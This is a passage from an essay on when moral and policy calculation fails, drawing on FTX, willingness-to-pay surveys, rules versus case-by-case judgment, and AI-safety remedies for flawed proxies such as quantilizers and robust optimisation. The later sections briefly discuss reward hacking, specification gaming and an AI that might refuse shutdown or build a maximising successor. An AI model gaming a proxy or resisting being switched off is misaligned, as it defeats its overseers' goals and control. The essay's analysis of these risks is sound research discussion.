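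The first strategy is not necessarily irrational for someone who values money exactly in proportion to its amount. But that assumption has to be almost perfectly true, because the bet is worth taking only if doubling the money does at least 1.96 times as much good. Doubling usually does less good than that when a donor funds the best projects first, and Bankman-Fried planned to give billions to a few fairly small causes.

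The game also leaves out any harm that a loss does to other people. If that harm is worth more than about 4 per cent of the stake, the expected value of a round falls below the stake. An exchange that loses its customers' savings does far more harm than that. Utilitarians should therefore reject most realistic versions of the bet on utilitarian grounds alone.

### Moral theory or ordinary fraud

Customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX in November 2022, and FTX could not pay them because Alameda had taken much of it. A year later a jury in New York convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him in March 2024 and found that customers had lost $8 billion, investors in FTX $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion. Kaplan also found that Bankman-Fried had lied under oath at his trial.

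Some of the evidence links Bankman-Fried's crime to utilitarianism. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that view. She also said he would flip a coin that might destroy the world if winning would make it more than twice as good. Kaplan referred to this at the sentencing and treated it as typical of Bankman-Fried's behaviour. He thought Bankman-Fried regretted making "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught".

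But nobody has produced a calculation showing that Bankman-Fried expected the theft to do good, and the most relevant one in the evidence was a reason for caution. Ellison testified that in 2021 he asked her what would happen if Alameda put another $3 billion into investments and the market then fell. She calculated that Alameda would have great trouble repaying its lenders without using customers' money, and he went ahead with the investments. It is hard to describe that as following a calculation, unless he privately thought a crash was very unlikely.

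Ordinary fraud explains most of the facts about FTX. Two other crypto companies, Celsius and Terraform Labs, collapsed in the same year, and their founders, who had no reputation for utilitarianism, later pleaded guilty to fraud. FTX had weak controls and a founder whom nobody could overrule, and it spent heavily on property and celebrity advertising. Shortly after FTX's collapse, Bankman-Fried agreed with a journalist that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, though he later said he had meant other kinds of corporate virtue. Because he was convicted of fraud, both statements are weak evidence of his motives.

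The theory may still have influenced Bankman-Fried. Someone who values the tenth billion dollars as much as the first has fewer reasons to stop gambling than a greedy person who already has a billion. Believing that one's wealth will save lives can also make it easier to excuse a lie. On the available evidence, risk-neutral giving probably helps explain why he kept raising the stakes, but not why he used other people's money. The jury had to decide whether he intended to deceive, so its verdict doesn't settle which ideas motivated him.

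Kaplan also rejected the defence that customers would get their money back, comparing it to the argument of a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins. In October 2024 a court later approved a plan to pay most customers more than their accounts had been worth when FTX collapsed, partly because FTX's investments had recovered in value. Two months before the collapse, Karnofsky had warned fellow effective altruists that maximising is perilous.

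### What three chosen cases cannot show

These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often moral calculation fails. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has used the cost per QALY to judge treatments since 1999. Patients and drug companies often dispute its decisions, but the system has lasted. It attracts less attention than Oregon's list, which ranked dental treatment close to treatment for appendicitis.

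The cases also don't show what people would have done without the numbers. Before 1989, Oregon rationed care by leaving many poor people without insurance. China's government had caused a far worse disaster with the Great Leap Forward, a rushed attempt to industrialise that led to a famine and killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961. The same kind of state caused that disaster without a population model, and local officials invented harvest figures because they were afraid to report the true ones. The power to ignore objections may therefore matter more than the use of mathematics, though two Chinese examples are not enough to establish that.

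A fair test would start from a list of decisions drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, including some that officials made by rule or instinct. Flyvbjerg and Bester came closer to this with their sample of 2,062 public works projects, but all of those projects had forecasts, so the sample provides no evidence about governments that never made any.

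## When to calculate and when to follow rules

Oregon's list and China's birth targets became famous partly because others could check the written numbers. People who decide without numbers also make mistakes but leave fewer records of them, so researchers have mostly had to look for those mistakes in experiments.

### What people pay to save a bird

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected officials to base their damage claims on surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect nature, so it hired a team to test such surveys. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes how the team stopped shoppers in two malls in Georgia and asked what their households would pay for nets to keep migrating waterfowl out of oil ponds. Each of the 1,205 respondents read that the nets would save either 2,000,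 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

After the team removed protest answers and implausible sums, the average payments were $80, $78 and $88. The median was $25 in all three groups. On average, respondents therefore offered about 4 cents a bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third.

The economist Richard Carson, who defends surveys of this kind, pointed out in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997) that the questionnaires also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. This was a flaw, because someone who cares mainly about the survival of the flock could reasonably see little difference between these figures. When Carson reanalysed the data without the most extreme answers, payments did rise, by about $8.50 for each extra 1 per cent of the population saved. He still counts the study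 as evidence that people ignored the numbers, but he lists more than 30 other tests and thinks careful surveys can avoid the problem.

Later reviewers have been less optimistic. Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, collected 111 studies of environmental goods that people value without using them. The share that failed a test of sensitivity to scale rose from 49 per cent up to 2001 to 59 per cent after that. Scope elasticity, roughly the percentage by which payment rises when the good grows by 1 per cent, was below 0.2 in 12 of the 21 studies that allowed the calculation and above 0.5 in only three. For the Georgia birds it was about 0.02.

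Better presentation may help people take scale into account. Chung (2025) showed people the Amazon rainforest on video or in virtual reality, then asked what they would pay to protect 20 or 50 per cent of it. The elasticity was nearly 0.6 in both formats, which means people would pay about 70 per cent more to protect two and a half times as much forest.

A flat response is not always a mistake, either. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, list 13 possible explanations for it, some of them sensible. For instance, the first few thousand birds may matter more to someone than the next few thousand, or a respondent may doubt that a large programme would work.

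These excuses are harder to apply to human deaths. The essay *Scope Insensitivity* cites a survey about chlorinated drinking water in which the stated risk rose from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people. The risk rose about 600-fold, but the amount people would pay rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. If the payment would have removed the risk completely, these amounts work out to about $945,000 per death prevented at the lower risk and $6,300 at the higher. *Potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity* lists similar findings for charitable gifts and emotional reactions.

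An official who ranked programmes by how strongly she felt about them would treat a hundredfold difference in the number of birds saved as almost nothing. Multiplying by the number of birds corrects that mistake, but it doesn't oblige anyone to spend a hundred times as much of their own money to save a hundred times as many birds.

### Formulas against experts

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behaviour in which professionals and a formula predicted the same thing, such as a diagnosis or whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. By one count, the formulas did substantially better in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, while the results were close in the other 65.

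A later review of mental health practitioners covered 67 studies from 56 years of research. In its most carefully chosen sample, the formulas were 13 per cent more accurate than the practitioners. The formulas can be very crude. In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that giving every factor equal weight often works nearly as well as finding the best weights, provided somebody has picked the right factors.

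Professionals reply that they notice things a formula leaves out. Paul Meehl, the psychologist who started this research in 1954, agreed that they sometimes do. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but you know he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. But people make exceptions like this too often. The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that had started using a test to rank job applicants. Managers who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner.

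This research supports health authorities that use formulas to predict who will attend a clinic. It gives much less support to someone estimating the long-run effects of a single decision, because the formulas predicted observable outcomes and researchers had usually fitted them to many earlier cases. The results also favour rules as much as calculation, since a formula is a rule, fixed in advance, for combining evidence. A clinician who judges each patient afresh is in much the same position as a utilitarian who decides case by case whether to lie.

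### Sixty thousand lives a year

If officials do not compare costs and benefits, they may spend millions on one safety measure and neglect another that would save more people for less. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 American measures. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved, against a median of $42,000.

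Tammy Tengs and her supervisor John Graham then looked at the 185 measures with national figures. In a report for NCPA, a free-market think tank, Tengs says these measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones would have saved 1,230,000 years. Elsewhere she and Graham put the difference at about 60,000 lives a year.

One of her examples compares screening black newborns for sickle cell anaemia, which costs $236 per year of life saved, with controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, which costs $5.4 million per year of life saved. Moving $45,000 from emission control to screening would add 192 years of life for the children. The plants' workers and neighbours would lose about three days in total.

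Lisa Heinzerling, the law professor who later co-wrote *Priceless*, examined where the 60,000 came from in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002). She found that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental and that the government had never put 79 of these into effect. Tengs testified that the study had treated only 20 measures as completely unused. The study therefore counted spending on at least 59 environmental rules that nobody had imposed, and "moved" that money to better uses. Tengs answered that experts had thought some of these measures might be partly in use anyway. Heinzerling found it implausible that companies would adopt such expensive controls voluntarily.

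The study also counted only years of life, so it gave no value to preventing a non-fatal illness or saving a river. It discounted future years at 5 per cent, so for a 35-year-old who would live to 77, the last year counted as about an eighth of a year. Cancers often appear decades after exposure, so discounting made controls on toxic substances look worse than most other measures.

Heinzerling also objects to how people used the result. Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder" and cited the research to Congress as a reason to reform regulation. But more than half of the possible gain came from medicine, including advice on giving up smoking, and less than 2 per cent from rearranging the Environmental Protection Agency's spending. Tengs herself protested that the two papers were not about that agency. In 2001 Graham took charge of the White House office that reviews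 regulations.

The figure of 60,000 is therefore unreliable, and nobody outside the project can tell by how much, because the researchers did not publish which measures they had counted as in use. The comparison between the newborns and the phosphorus plants is much more reliable, because the two costs differ by a factor of about 23,000 and even large errors in both would not reverse their order. Calculation works best when the gap is this large and an agency may freely choose between the options.

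### Mill's almanac

Breaking a promise or deceiving the public is a different kind of choice. Critics in John Stuart Mill's day complained that nobody has time to work out the effects on general happiness before acting. Mill replied in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people have had "the whole past duration of the human species" to learn how acts such as murder and theft affect happiness, so they don't need to start again each time they are tempted. He compared moral rules to the almanac that sailors take to sea with the astronomical calculations already done.

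Mill thought these rules could be improved, like the rules of any practical art. His reply works best for situations that people have met many times. An almanac is reliable because the stars move predictably, but people have less experience to draw on when deciding, say, whether to publish the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus.

Having time to calculate is also not enough. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that we should never break a generally useful rule, because even if breaking it is sometimes right, we can never know when. Simple arithmetic supports a weaker version of his claim.

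Suppose a civil servant has 10,000 opportunities to lie to the public, and lying would be best in 1 per cent of them. She is a good judge, who recognises 90 per cent of the cases where lying is best and wrongly concludes that she should lie in only 10 per cent of the others.

- She correctly decides to lie in 90 of the 100 exceptional cases.
- She wrongly decides to lie in 990 of the 9,900 ordinary ones.
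- Of her 1,080 decisions to lie, 90 are right, which is about 8 per cent.

She is right about 90 per cent of all cases, yet when she concludes that she should break the rule, she is wrong eleven times out of twelve. This happens because ordinary cases are so much more common. The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Cases where breaking the rule is best | Mistakes in ordinary cases | Verdicts to break it that are right |
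| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 1% | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |

Nobody has measured these rates for real moral decisions. People who would benefit from a lie probably make more mistakes in the ordinary cases, so following the rule matters most when the person tempted to break it has something to gain. A second opinion helps if the two people's errors are independent. If two such judges, equally good, must both agree before lying, about 45 per cent of their decisions to lie are right. A colleague who wants the same project to succeed is likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds much less.

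None of this counts against the health authority's calculation, because neither of its programmes breaks a moral rule, and a rule against lying will not help it choose which one to fund.

### One optimist out of five

Several people can often take the same step independently. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the details would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

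Suppose publication would be harmful, and each of five scientists independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. So there is a 41 per cent chance of harmful publication, though each scientist is fairly reliable. With ten scientists, the chance is 65 per cent.

Bostrom and his co-authors call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It is related to the optimizer's curse, because the scientist with the most optimistic estimate effectively makes the decision. This can happen even if none of the scientists is selfish or careless. If they agreed to publish only when at least three of the five were in favour, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 1 per cent.

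If voting is impossible, a scientist can consider why the others, who know the same facts, have not acted. Their inaction usually means that her own estimate is too high. This is a good reason to follow the group when everyone has considered the question honestly, but a poor one for a whistleblower whose colleagues stay silent to protect their jobs. Deference can also prevent a good publication. If any one of the five could veto it, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly doing so, they would block it 41 per cent of the time.

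### Two levels of thinking

Utilitarians can accept all these arguments, because they are about consequences, but they then have to explain what a rule is for. J. J. C. Smart thought moral rules were rules of thumb. He argued that if you know breaking a rule would do more good this time, keeping it is mere "rule worship". The civil servant's figures do not contradict him, since he was talking about what she should do if she knew. But she never knows that a case is an exception. She can only judge that it is, and her judgment is fallible.

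R. M. Hare developed the fullest answer in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who could always work out the best act and would need no rules. He contrasted the archangel with someone who cannot reason about morality at all and has to live by principles learned from others. Everybody is partly like both. Hare thought that in daily life we should act on firm, fairly simple principles and feel bad about breaking them. In calm moments, we should use *critical* thinking, which is utilitarian, to choose the principles and settle conflicts between them.

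Hare's scheme has people calculate when they can do so most reliably, before temptation arises and with many cases in view. It also separates two kinds of rule that people often confuse. People set aside a rule of thumb when they have better information, but they keep to a *policy* even then, because they have decided that allowing exceptions would do more harm than the occasional bad result of keeping it. A utilitarian can have reasons to adopt either, and the civil servant's figures are a reason to make honesty a policy.

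Bernard Williams doubted that anyone could live on both levels. An honest person refuses to lie because it would be a lie. If she also believes that her honesty is just a useful device, she always has a reason to wonder whether it is useful today. Hare replied that he did his own moral thinking in this way. Many people do something similar when less is at stake. An investor, for example, may know that a rule against selling in a panic is only a tool and keep to it anyway. It is less clear whether people could keep to a rule in this way when following it seems to result in deaths.

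### Keeping the theory quiet

Henry Sidgwick had already taken this line of thought to an awkward conclusion in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He argued that if a few well-informed people can make exceptions safely, but everyone else would copy them badly, it may be right for the few to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend in public. Sidgwick saw that announcing this would defeat the purpose, so he concluded that the opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret". He added that such puzzles would disappear in a society of enlightened utilitarians.

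Critics later called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. They objected to an elite managing other people's beliefs for their own good. In practice, the unilateralist's curse also applies to people who think they belong to the few, and secrecy keeps outsiders from correcting them. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in 2010, and an isolated secret kindness is hard to condemn. But as advice to officials, his conclusion appeals most to those who overestimate their own judgment.

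Williams thought the problem went further than secrecy. If the world goes better when people do not think as utilitarians, then utilitarianism requires them to stop thinking that way. He wrote in 1973 that its fate is "to usher itself from the scene". Either a small elite continues to believe the theory, as Sidgwick suggested, or nobody does, in which case it is unclear what is left of it.

Derek Parfit answered in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a theory can be self-defeating in this way and still be true. He distinguished two cases:

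- A theory is *indirectly self-defeating* if people who try to achieve its aims achieve them less well. Parfit's example is a mother who could help a stranger much more than she could help her own child. She helps her child because she loves him. By the utilitarian standard she acts wrongly, but a world without such love would be worse, so she was right to keep the motive that led her to do it. Parfit called this "blameless wrongdoing".
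- A theory is *self-effacing* if it tells people to believe a different theory. Parfit imagined that Satan rules the universe and makes belief in the best theory, whichever it is, have bad effects. That would be a reason to get rid of the belief, but it would not make the theory false.

This argument succeeds against the claim that self-effacement refutes utilitarianism, because almost every moral theory that gives any weight to consequences would recommend false beliefs if enough lives depended on it. The argument also completes the defence that Bales began by separating what makes acts right from how people should decide. A utilitarian can say that the correct decision procedure is whichever one does best, so no available alternative can predictably do better.

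That last claim is true by definition, so it does not help identify the best procedure. The evidence that strict rules beat case-by-case judgment, such as the study of hiring managers, comes from choices much simpler than whether to start a war. A person who wants moral advice may fairly ask why she should call herself a utilitarian if following her theory means acting like everybody else. The usual answer is that the theory still affects which rules she adopts and how much she gives away.

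### Jim and the captain

Williams's other objection does not depend on mistakes. In his example, Jim, a botanist, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as a guest's privilege, the chance to shoot one captive himself, after which the other nineteen will go free. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. The captives beg him to accept.

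For a utilitarian, Jim should obviously shoot. Williams thought this was probably the right answer, but he denied that it was obvious. The utilitarian calculation gives no weight to whether Jim or the captain does the killing, and it makes Jim as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. Williams argued that this attacks a person's *integrity*, because it requires him to drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that efficient.

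A follower of Hare would say that Jim's horror of killing is a valuable disposition, even if he should overcome it here. Williams had already objected that Jim cannot regard his horror as merely a useful feeling and remain the sort of person who has it. Critics of Williams answer that saving nineteen people matters far more than preserving Jim's sense of himself.

Williams stipulates that the captain will keep his word, so the case tests the standard of rightness rather than the arithmetic. In real life, Jim would have to wonder whether the captain would keep his word and whether he would make the same offer to the next visitor. Those doubts give a utilitarian practical reasons to hesitate, but Williams had different reasons in mind.

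### Karnofsky's warning

In September 2022 Holden Karnofsky revived the practical worry from inside effective altruism. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky (2022) argued that maximising anything means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are really sure you have chosen the right thing. He added that effective altruists are trying to maximise "the good", which they cannot define or measure and deeply disagree about. He briefly compared this to the fear that a powerful AI system will pursue a goal that is not quite right.

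Some effective altruists think that the more people there are in the far future, the better, while others think nearly the opposite. If both groups maximised without restraint, they would be enemies. Karnofsky also thought it unclear whether utilitarianism recommends keeping promises and telling the truth when a lie would raise more money. If 80 per cent of utilitarians in the movement decided that it does and 20 per cent that it does not, the movement would have an unusually large number of liars. Honest members would then have less reason to stay honest, since honesty works best where it is common.

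Karnofsky believed that effective altruists mostly avoid these dangers, but because of their ordinary decency rather than their ideas. One reader of his essay objected that daily life pushes people towards moderation much harder than the theory pushes them away from it, because they want to be liked and to live normal lives. That may be true of most effective altruists, but such pressures may be weak for a few powerful ones.

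Defenders of utilitarianism reply that a competent utilitarian would foresee all this. Ordinary moral rules do an enormous amount of good, and claims that some atrocity serves the greater good have nearly always turned out to be false. So when someone calculates that fraud would do the most good, the calculation is probably wrong. These defenders think Karnofsky has described people who maximise badly, and that the solution is to explain the theory properly, including its reasons for keeping the rules.

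They say much the same about the *abusability objection*, which is that if utilitarianism were widely accepted, careless or dishonest people could more easily excuse terrible acts. Any theory can be misused, and vague ones leave plenty of room for self-serving readings. Telling people that utilitarianism permits atrocities might even encourage some of its followers to commit them. The law can also enforce the rules from outside. If an official tortures someone because she believes nothing else will stop a nuclear bomb, the law can still punish her afterwards, and she should be willing to go to prison if millions of lives really depend on it.

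Karnofsky argued that *spreading* a goal can be bad for the goal, and that the argument for honesty is not convincing enough to persuade nearly everyone who adopts the goal. The reply is right that misuse does not make a theory false, but Karnofsky did not say that it did. Both sides agree that people should keep the rules. They disagree about whether a utilitarian argument will make people do so, and neither offers much evidence.

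### When someone thinks the stakes are exceptional

We can use the civil servant's figures to test how far the utilitarian reply holds. Suppose that each wrongful lie loses 1 unit of value and each justified one gains some larger amount. Only one in twelve of her decisions to lie is right, so acting on them does more good than harm only if a justified lie gains more than 11 units. Such gains are rare in ordinary life, so a policy of honesty usually produces better results.

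Now suppose she believes that her project could prevent a catastrophe, and that a justified lie would gain 1,000 units. Of every twelve lies that seem best to her, one gains 1,000 units and the other eleven lose 1 each. On these figures she should lie whenever it seems best, even though she knows she is nearly always wrong.

She should also doubt her belief about the stakes, since it comes from the same fallible judgment. Perhaps only one in 200 people who hold such a belief about their own project is right, and for the rest a justified lie gains 2 units. The average gain is then about 7 units, and she should keep to the rule. But if she comes to believe that a million units are at stake, the average rises to about 5,000, and the calculation again favours breaking the rule. Her doubt gives her enough reason to keep to the rule only if it grows as fast as the claimed stakes, which is the difficulty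 that Pascal's mugger exploits.

A better protection is that the losses may grow with the stakes too. If the project is worth a million units, a scandal that destroyed it would lose all million. Suppose a justified lie gains the project's whole value, and each wrongful lie has some chance of destroying the project. If that chance is more than one in eleven, the lies do more harm than good however high the stakes are, because gains and losses rise together. This fits FTX, whose fraud damaged the causes its founder said he was serving.

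The protection fails if most of the harm falls on strangers, or if the liar is confident of never being found out. People who plan to deceive others usually are confident of this, so they are likely to underestimate the risk that should deter them. An audit, or a colleague with the power to say no, does not depend on the liar's estimate of that risk. A utilitarian who expects to face a decision about whether to deceive others therefore has reason to accept these checks beforehand, while the argument for them still seems obvious.

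Other moral theories are not completely safe either. Most people who believe in rights would allow a lie, and perhaps a killing, to prevent a large enough disaster, so a false belief that a disaster is coming can lead them astray too. Their threshold is higher, though, because they count a lie as bad in itself. Karnofsky, for example, thinks that honesty is "just good" as well as usually having good effects, and says he would be uneasy with an argument against it even if the reasoning looked sound. Nobody seems to have tested, at stakes anywhere near as high as these, whether people who feel this way keep their word under extreme pressure more often than utilitarians who have adopted honesty as a policy.

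## Ways to pursue good outcomes under an uncertain objective

A rule against lying does not help a health authority choose between two harmless programmes, so the authority still needs an objective. It may suspect that its objective is wrong without knowing how. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed several ways to act in that position. Each limits the harm from some mistakes but depends on getting something else right.

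### Stopping, or changing the proxy

The simplest remedy for a failing proxy is to stop maximising it. In what Neth calls "chill optimization", people choose the best proxy they can find, maximise it until things start getting worse overall, then stop and look for a better one. They need to know whether true value is rising or falling, but they don't have to measure it.

In Neth's example with happiness and beauty, the first step raised true value and every later step lowered it. Stopping after the first step would do almost as well as possible, but someone who noticed each loss one step late would stop at 5.17, below the starting value. The damage to the German forests took about a century to show clearly, so stopping at that point would not have saved them.

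Things can also get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, and people may then abandon a proxy that was doing good. Neth still thinks stopping is a plausible remedy in public policy, though a ministry may have legal reasons to keep pursuing a failing target. With an AI system, stopping also requires that the system let people switch it off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that continually changing the proxy can reach the best state. At each moment, the proxy covers only the feature where extra resources add most to true value and the feature where they add least. The machine moves resources from the second to the first and leaves the other features unchanged. Suppose their content website has 7 units of revenue, 5 of engagement, 5 of diversity and 1 of community well-being, a total of 18. Extra resources add seven times as much value in well-being as in revenue. Moving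 resources from revenue to well-being until each stands at 5 raises the total to 20, the maximum.

But the designers left well-being out of the original proxy because they could not measure it. As Neth points out, people who could measure every feature and its effect on true value would hardly need a proxy. Using several proxies is more practical, but all of them may miss the same thing. Both remedies therefore require at least a rough independent sense of true value, such as the health authority could get by talking to its patients.

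### Aiming for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that people lack the time and information to find the best option, so they *satisfice*, or settle for one that is good enough. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) describes a version in which a person sets a minimum for each thing she cares about and accepts an option that meets every minimum.

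Later writers recommend satisficing to protect against imperfect goals. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that AI development should meet several thresholds at once, perhaps including limits on energy use, without pursuing any one objective to the extreme. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies a similar idea to a chatbot's answers, maximising one goal while keeping the others above a minimum. The paper does not settle whether this stops results from getting worse when a system maximises a proxy too hard.

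Thresholds protect only the things somebody set a threshold for. If a planner in Neth's example demands at least 4 units of happiness and forgets beauty, an outcome with 4 units of happiness and no beauty counts as good enough. MIRI, an AI safety institute in California, raises another objection in *New paper* (2015). An AI system that only has to reach a threshold might do so by building a second system that maximises.

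Satisficing can still reduce the incentive to cheat. A reader of the essay *when to use quantilization* suggested paying teachers a bonus for reaching a certain test score, with nothing extra for exceeding it. Good teachers who care about education could expect to reach that score without drilling their pupils, though bad teachers would probably still drill theirs. A health authority could pay its clinics the same way if good clinics can be fairly sure of reaching the threshold.

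### Picking at random from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more precise way to optimise less. Her *quantilizer* starts with the actions people ordinarily take, weighted by frequency. It ranks them by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction, *q*. With *q* = 0.01, it picks from the top 1 per cent.

The rule limits how much harm a bad proxy can do:

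1. Suppose people ordinarily take some action with probability *p*.
2. If the action is outside the top 1 per cent, the quantilizer never takes it. If it is inside, its probability rises to at most *p*/0.01, or 100*p*.
3. An action's share of the expected harm is its probability multiplied by the harm it does, so no action's share rises more than a hundredfold.
4. Adding up all the actions, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of ordinary behaviour. For any *q*, the limit is 1/*q* times.

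Imagine a trading program whose proxy is profit. One in 10 million ordinary trades causes a crash that costs $1 billion, so the expected harm of an ordinary trade is $100. With *q* = 0.01, the program's expected harm is at most $10,000 a trade, even if every trade that causes a crash is among the most profitable. A maximiser would be certain to make such a trade if it found that trade to be the most profitable.

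This limit holds however bad the proxy is, and nobody has to know in advance which actions are dangerous. But it requires a good description of ordinary behaviour, and it is much weaker over a series of choices. If a disaster requires three separate decisions, each in the top 1 per cent, its probability can rise by a factor of 100 × 100 × 100, or a million. The limit also gives little protection if ordinary acts have enormous distant effects, both good and bad, because the quantilizer might then multiply the expected harm without a matching increase in the expected good.

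Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the method gives a better guarantee than copying people or maximising the proxy. He treats true value as the proxy score plus a hidden part that the designer left out. Suppose the hidden part can only lower the value, and ordinary behaviour loses at most 1 unit to it on average. A quantilizer then loses at most 1/*q*. With some invented proxy scores, the guarantee looks like this:

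| Fraction of ordinary behaviour | Average proxy score | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it (copying people) | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Top 10 per cent | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Top 1 per cent | 50 | 100 | −50 |

The best fraction is somewhere in the middle, but finding it requires estimating the hidden loss in ordinary behaviour. If the hidden effects could be hugely good or hugely bad, only copying people would give any guarantee.

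Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, the proxy for hopping forward was how far a robot leaned, and a program that maximised this made the robot fall over. Quantilizers did better than maximisers on all three tasks. Compared with copying people, they did clearly better on the hopping task and somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The experiments were small, but they give little reason to think that quantilizing usually improves on copying people.

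Cross and colleagues still recommend designs like quantilizers, because tests before deployment can miss a disastrous goal. Quantilizers are also one way to optimise mildly, which Marklund and colleagues showed can do better than taking no informed action.

### Preparing for the worst objective

Robust optimisation starts from a set of objectives, any of which might be the true one, and chooses the option whose worst score is highest. It protects against trusting one objective that turns out to be wrong. Suppose the health authority again thinks that a depressed patient's point is worth between half and twice as much as a pain patient's:

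| Unit | Pain clinic | Depression service | Better worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pain patients' points | 1,400 | 540 to 2,160 | Clinic |
| Depressed patients' points | 700 to 2,800 | 1,080 | Depression service |

The patients and the evidence are the same in both rows, but changing the unit reverses the decision. The authority has to put the possible objectives on a common scale before it can identify the worst case, and the rule does not provide that scale.

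Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, handle this by giving every objective in the set the same average and the same spread under some existing way of behaving, such as the current policy of an AI system. The set then contains every objective that has a correlation of *r* with the proxy under that behaviour. They prove that a new policy improves true value by at least

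*r* × *G* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*D* − *G*²)

Here *G* is the improvement in the proxy, in standard deviations, and *D* measures how far the new behaviour departs from the old. If *G* is 1 and *D* is 2, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees an improvement of about 0.46. A correlation of 0.6 gives −0.2, so the new policy could make things worse. In five simulated settings, policies trained this way did better in the worst case than policies from an earlier method that relied on a single proxy and penalised departures from existing behaviour.

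The guarantee holds only if the true objective is in the set and the new policy does nothing that the old one never did. Choosing *r* is also difficult, because measuring the correlation would require the true scores. A designer who assumes a correlation of 0.9 when it is really 0.6 will expect a gain but may get a loss.

A wide set of views is less likely to omit one that matters, but it can make the rule useless. If the authority includes a view on which saving lives is bad because the world is overpopulated, every life-saving programme has a negative worst case, and following the rule may mean leaving the money in the bank. The rule gives this view as much influence as any other, however implausible the authority thinks it is.

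### Weighing moral theories

Someone who finds some objectives more plausible than others can weight them accordingly. The default method in *Moral Uncertainty*, called maximising *expected choiceworthiness*, weights each theory's support for an act by confidence in the theory, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total. This avoids relying entirely on a theory that may be false, but it assumes that different theories' numbers share a unit.

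*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and will probably die before his next delivery in two hours. He could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission, but she may need it. If a death counts as −10, the paper's probabilities give waiting an expected value of −8.4 and stealing −5, so a utilitarian favours stealing by 3.4 units.

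Suppose Hal is 70 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 30 per cent confident in a theory that forbids theft. Stealing has the higher expected choiceworthiness only if the theft is a wrong of less than about 7.9 units (0.7 × 3.4 / 0.3). Hal therefore has to know whether the theft is worse than about four-fifths of a death, and neither theory provides that comparison. If the second theory forbids theft absolutely and he represents this as an infinite wrong, even 1 per cent confidence in it rules out stealing. Szabo and Modgil (2025) call such results fanatical in *Accounting for Context*.

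One proposed solution is to rescale the theories so that their scores have the same spread. But if Hal rescales over just these two options, both theories end up with the same gap between the options, so the theory he finds more plausible always wins, regardless of how much is at stake.

Kolker and colleagues avoid the need for a common unit by considering what people could reasonably regret. In their example, a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, people can later object that it gave up a chance to save lives. If it researches the drug and fails, nobody can make that kind of objection, because the company had good reason to take the risk. The people responsible for a machine can also rank the theories it uses, but then the top theory overrides the rest, which is a form of the trumping problem.

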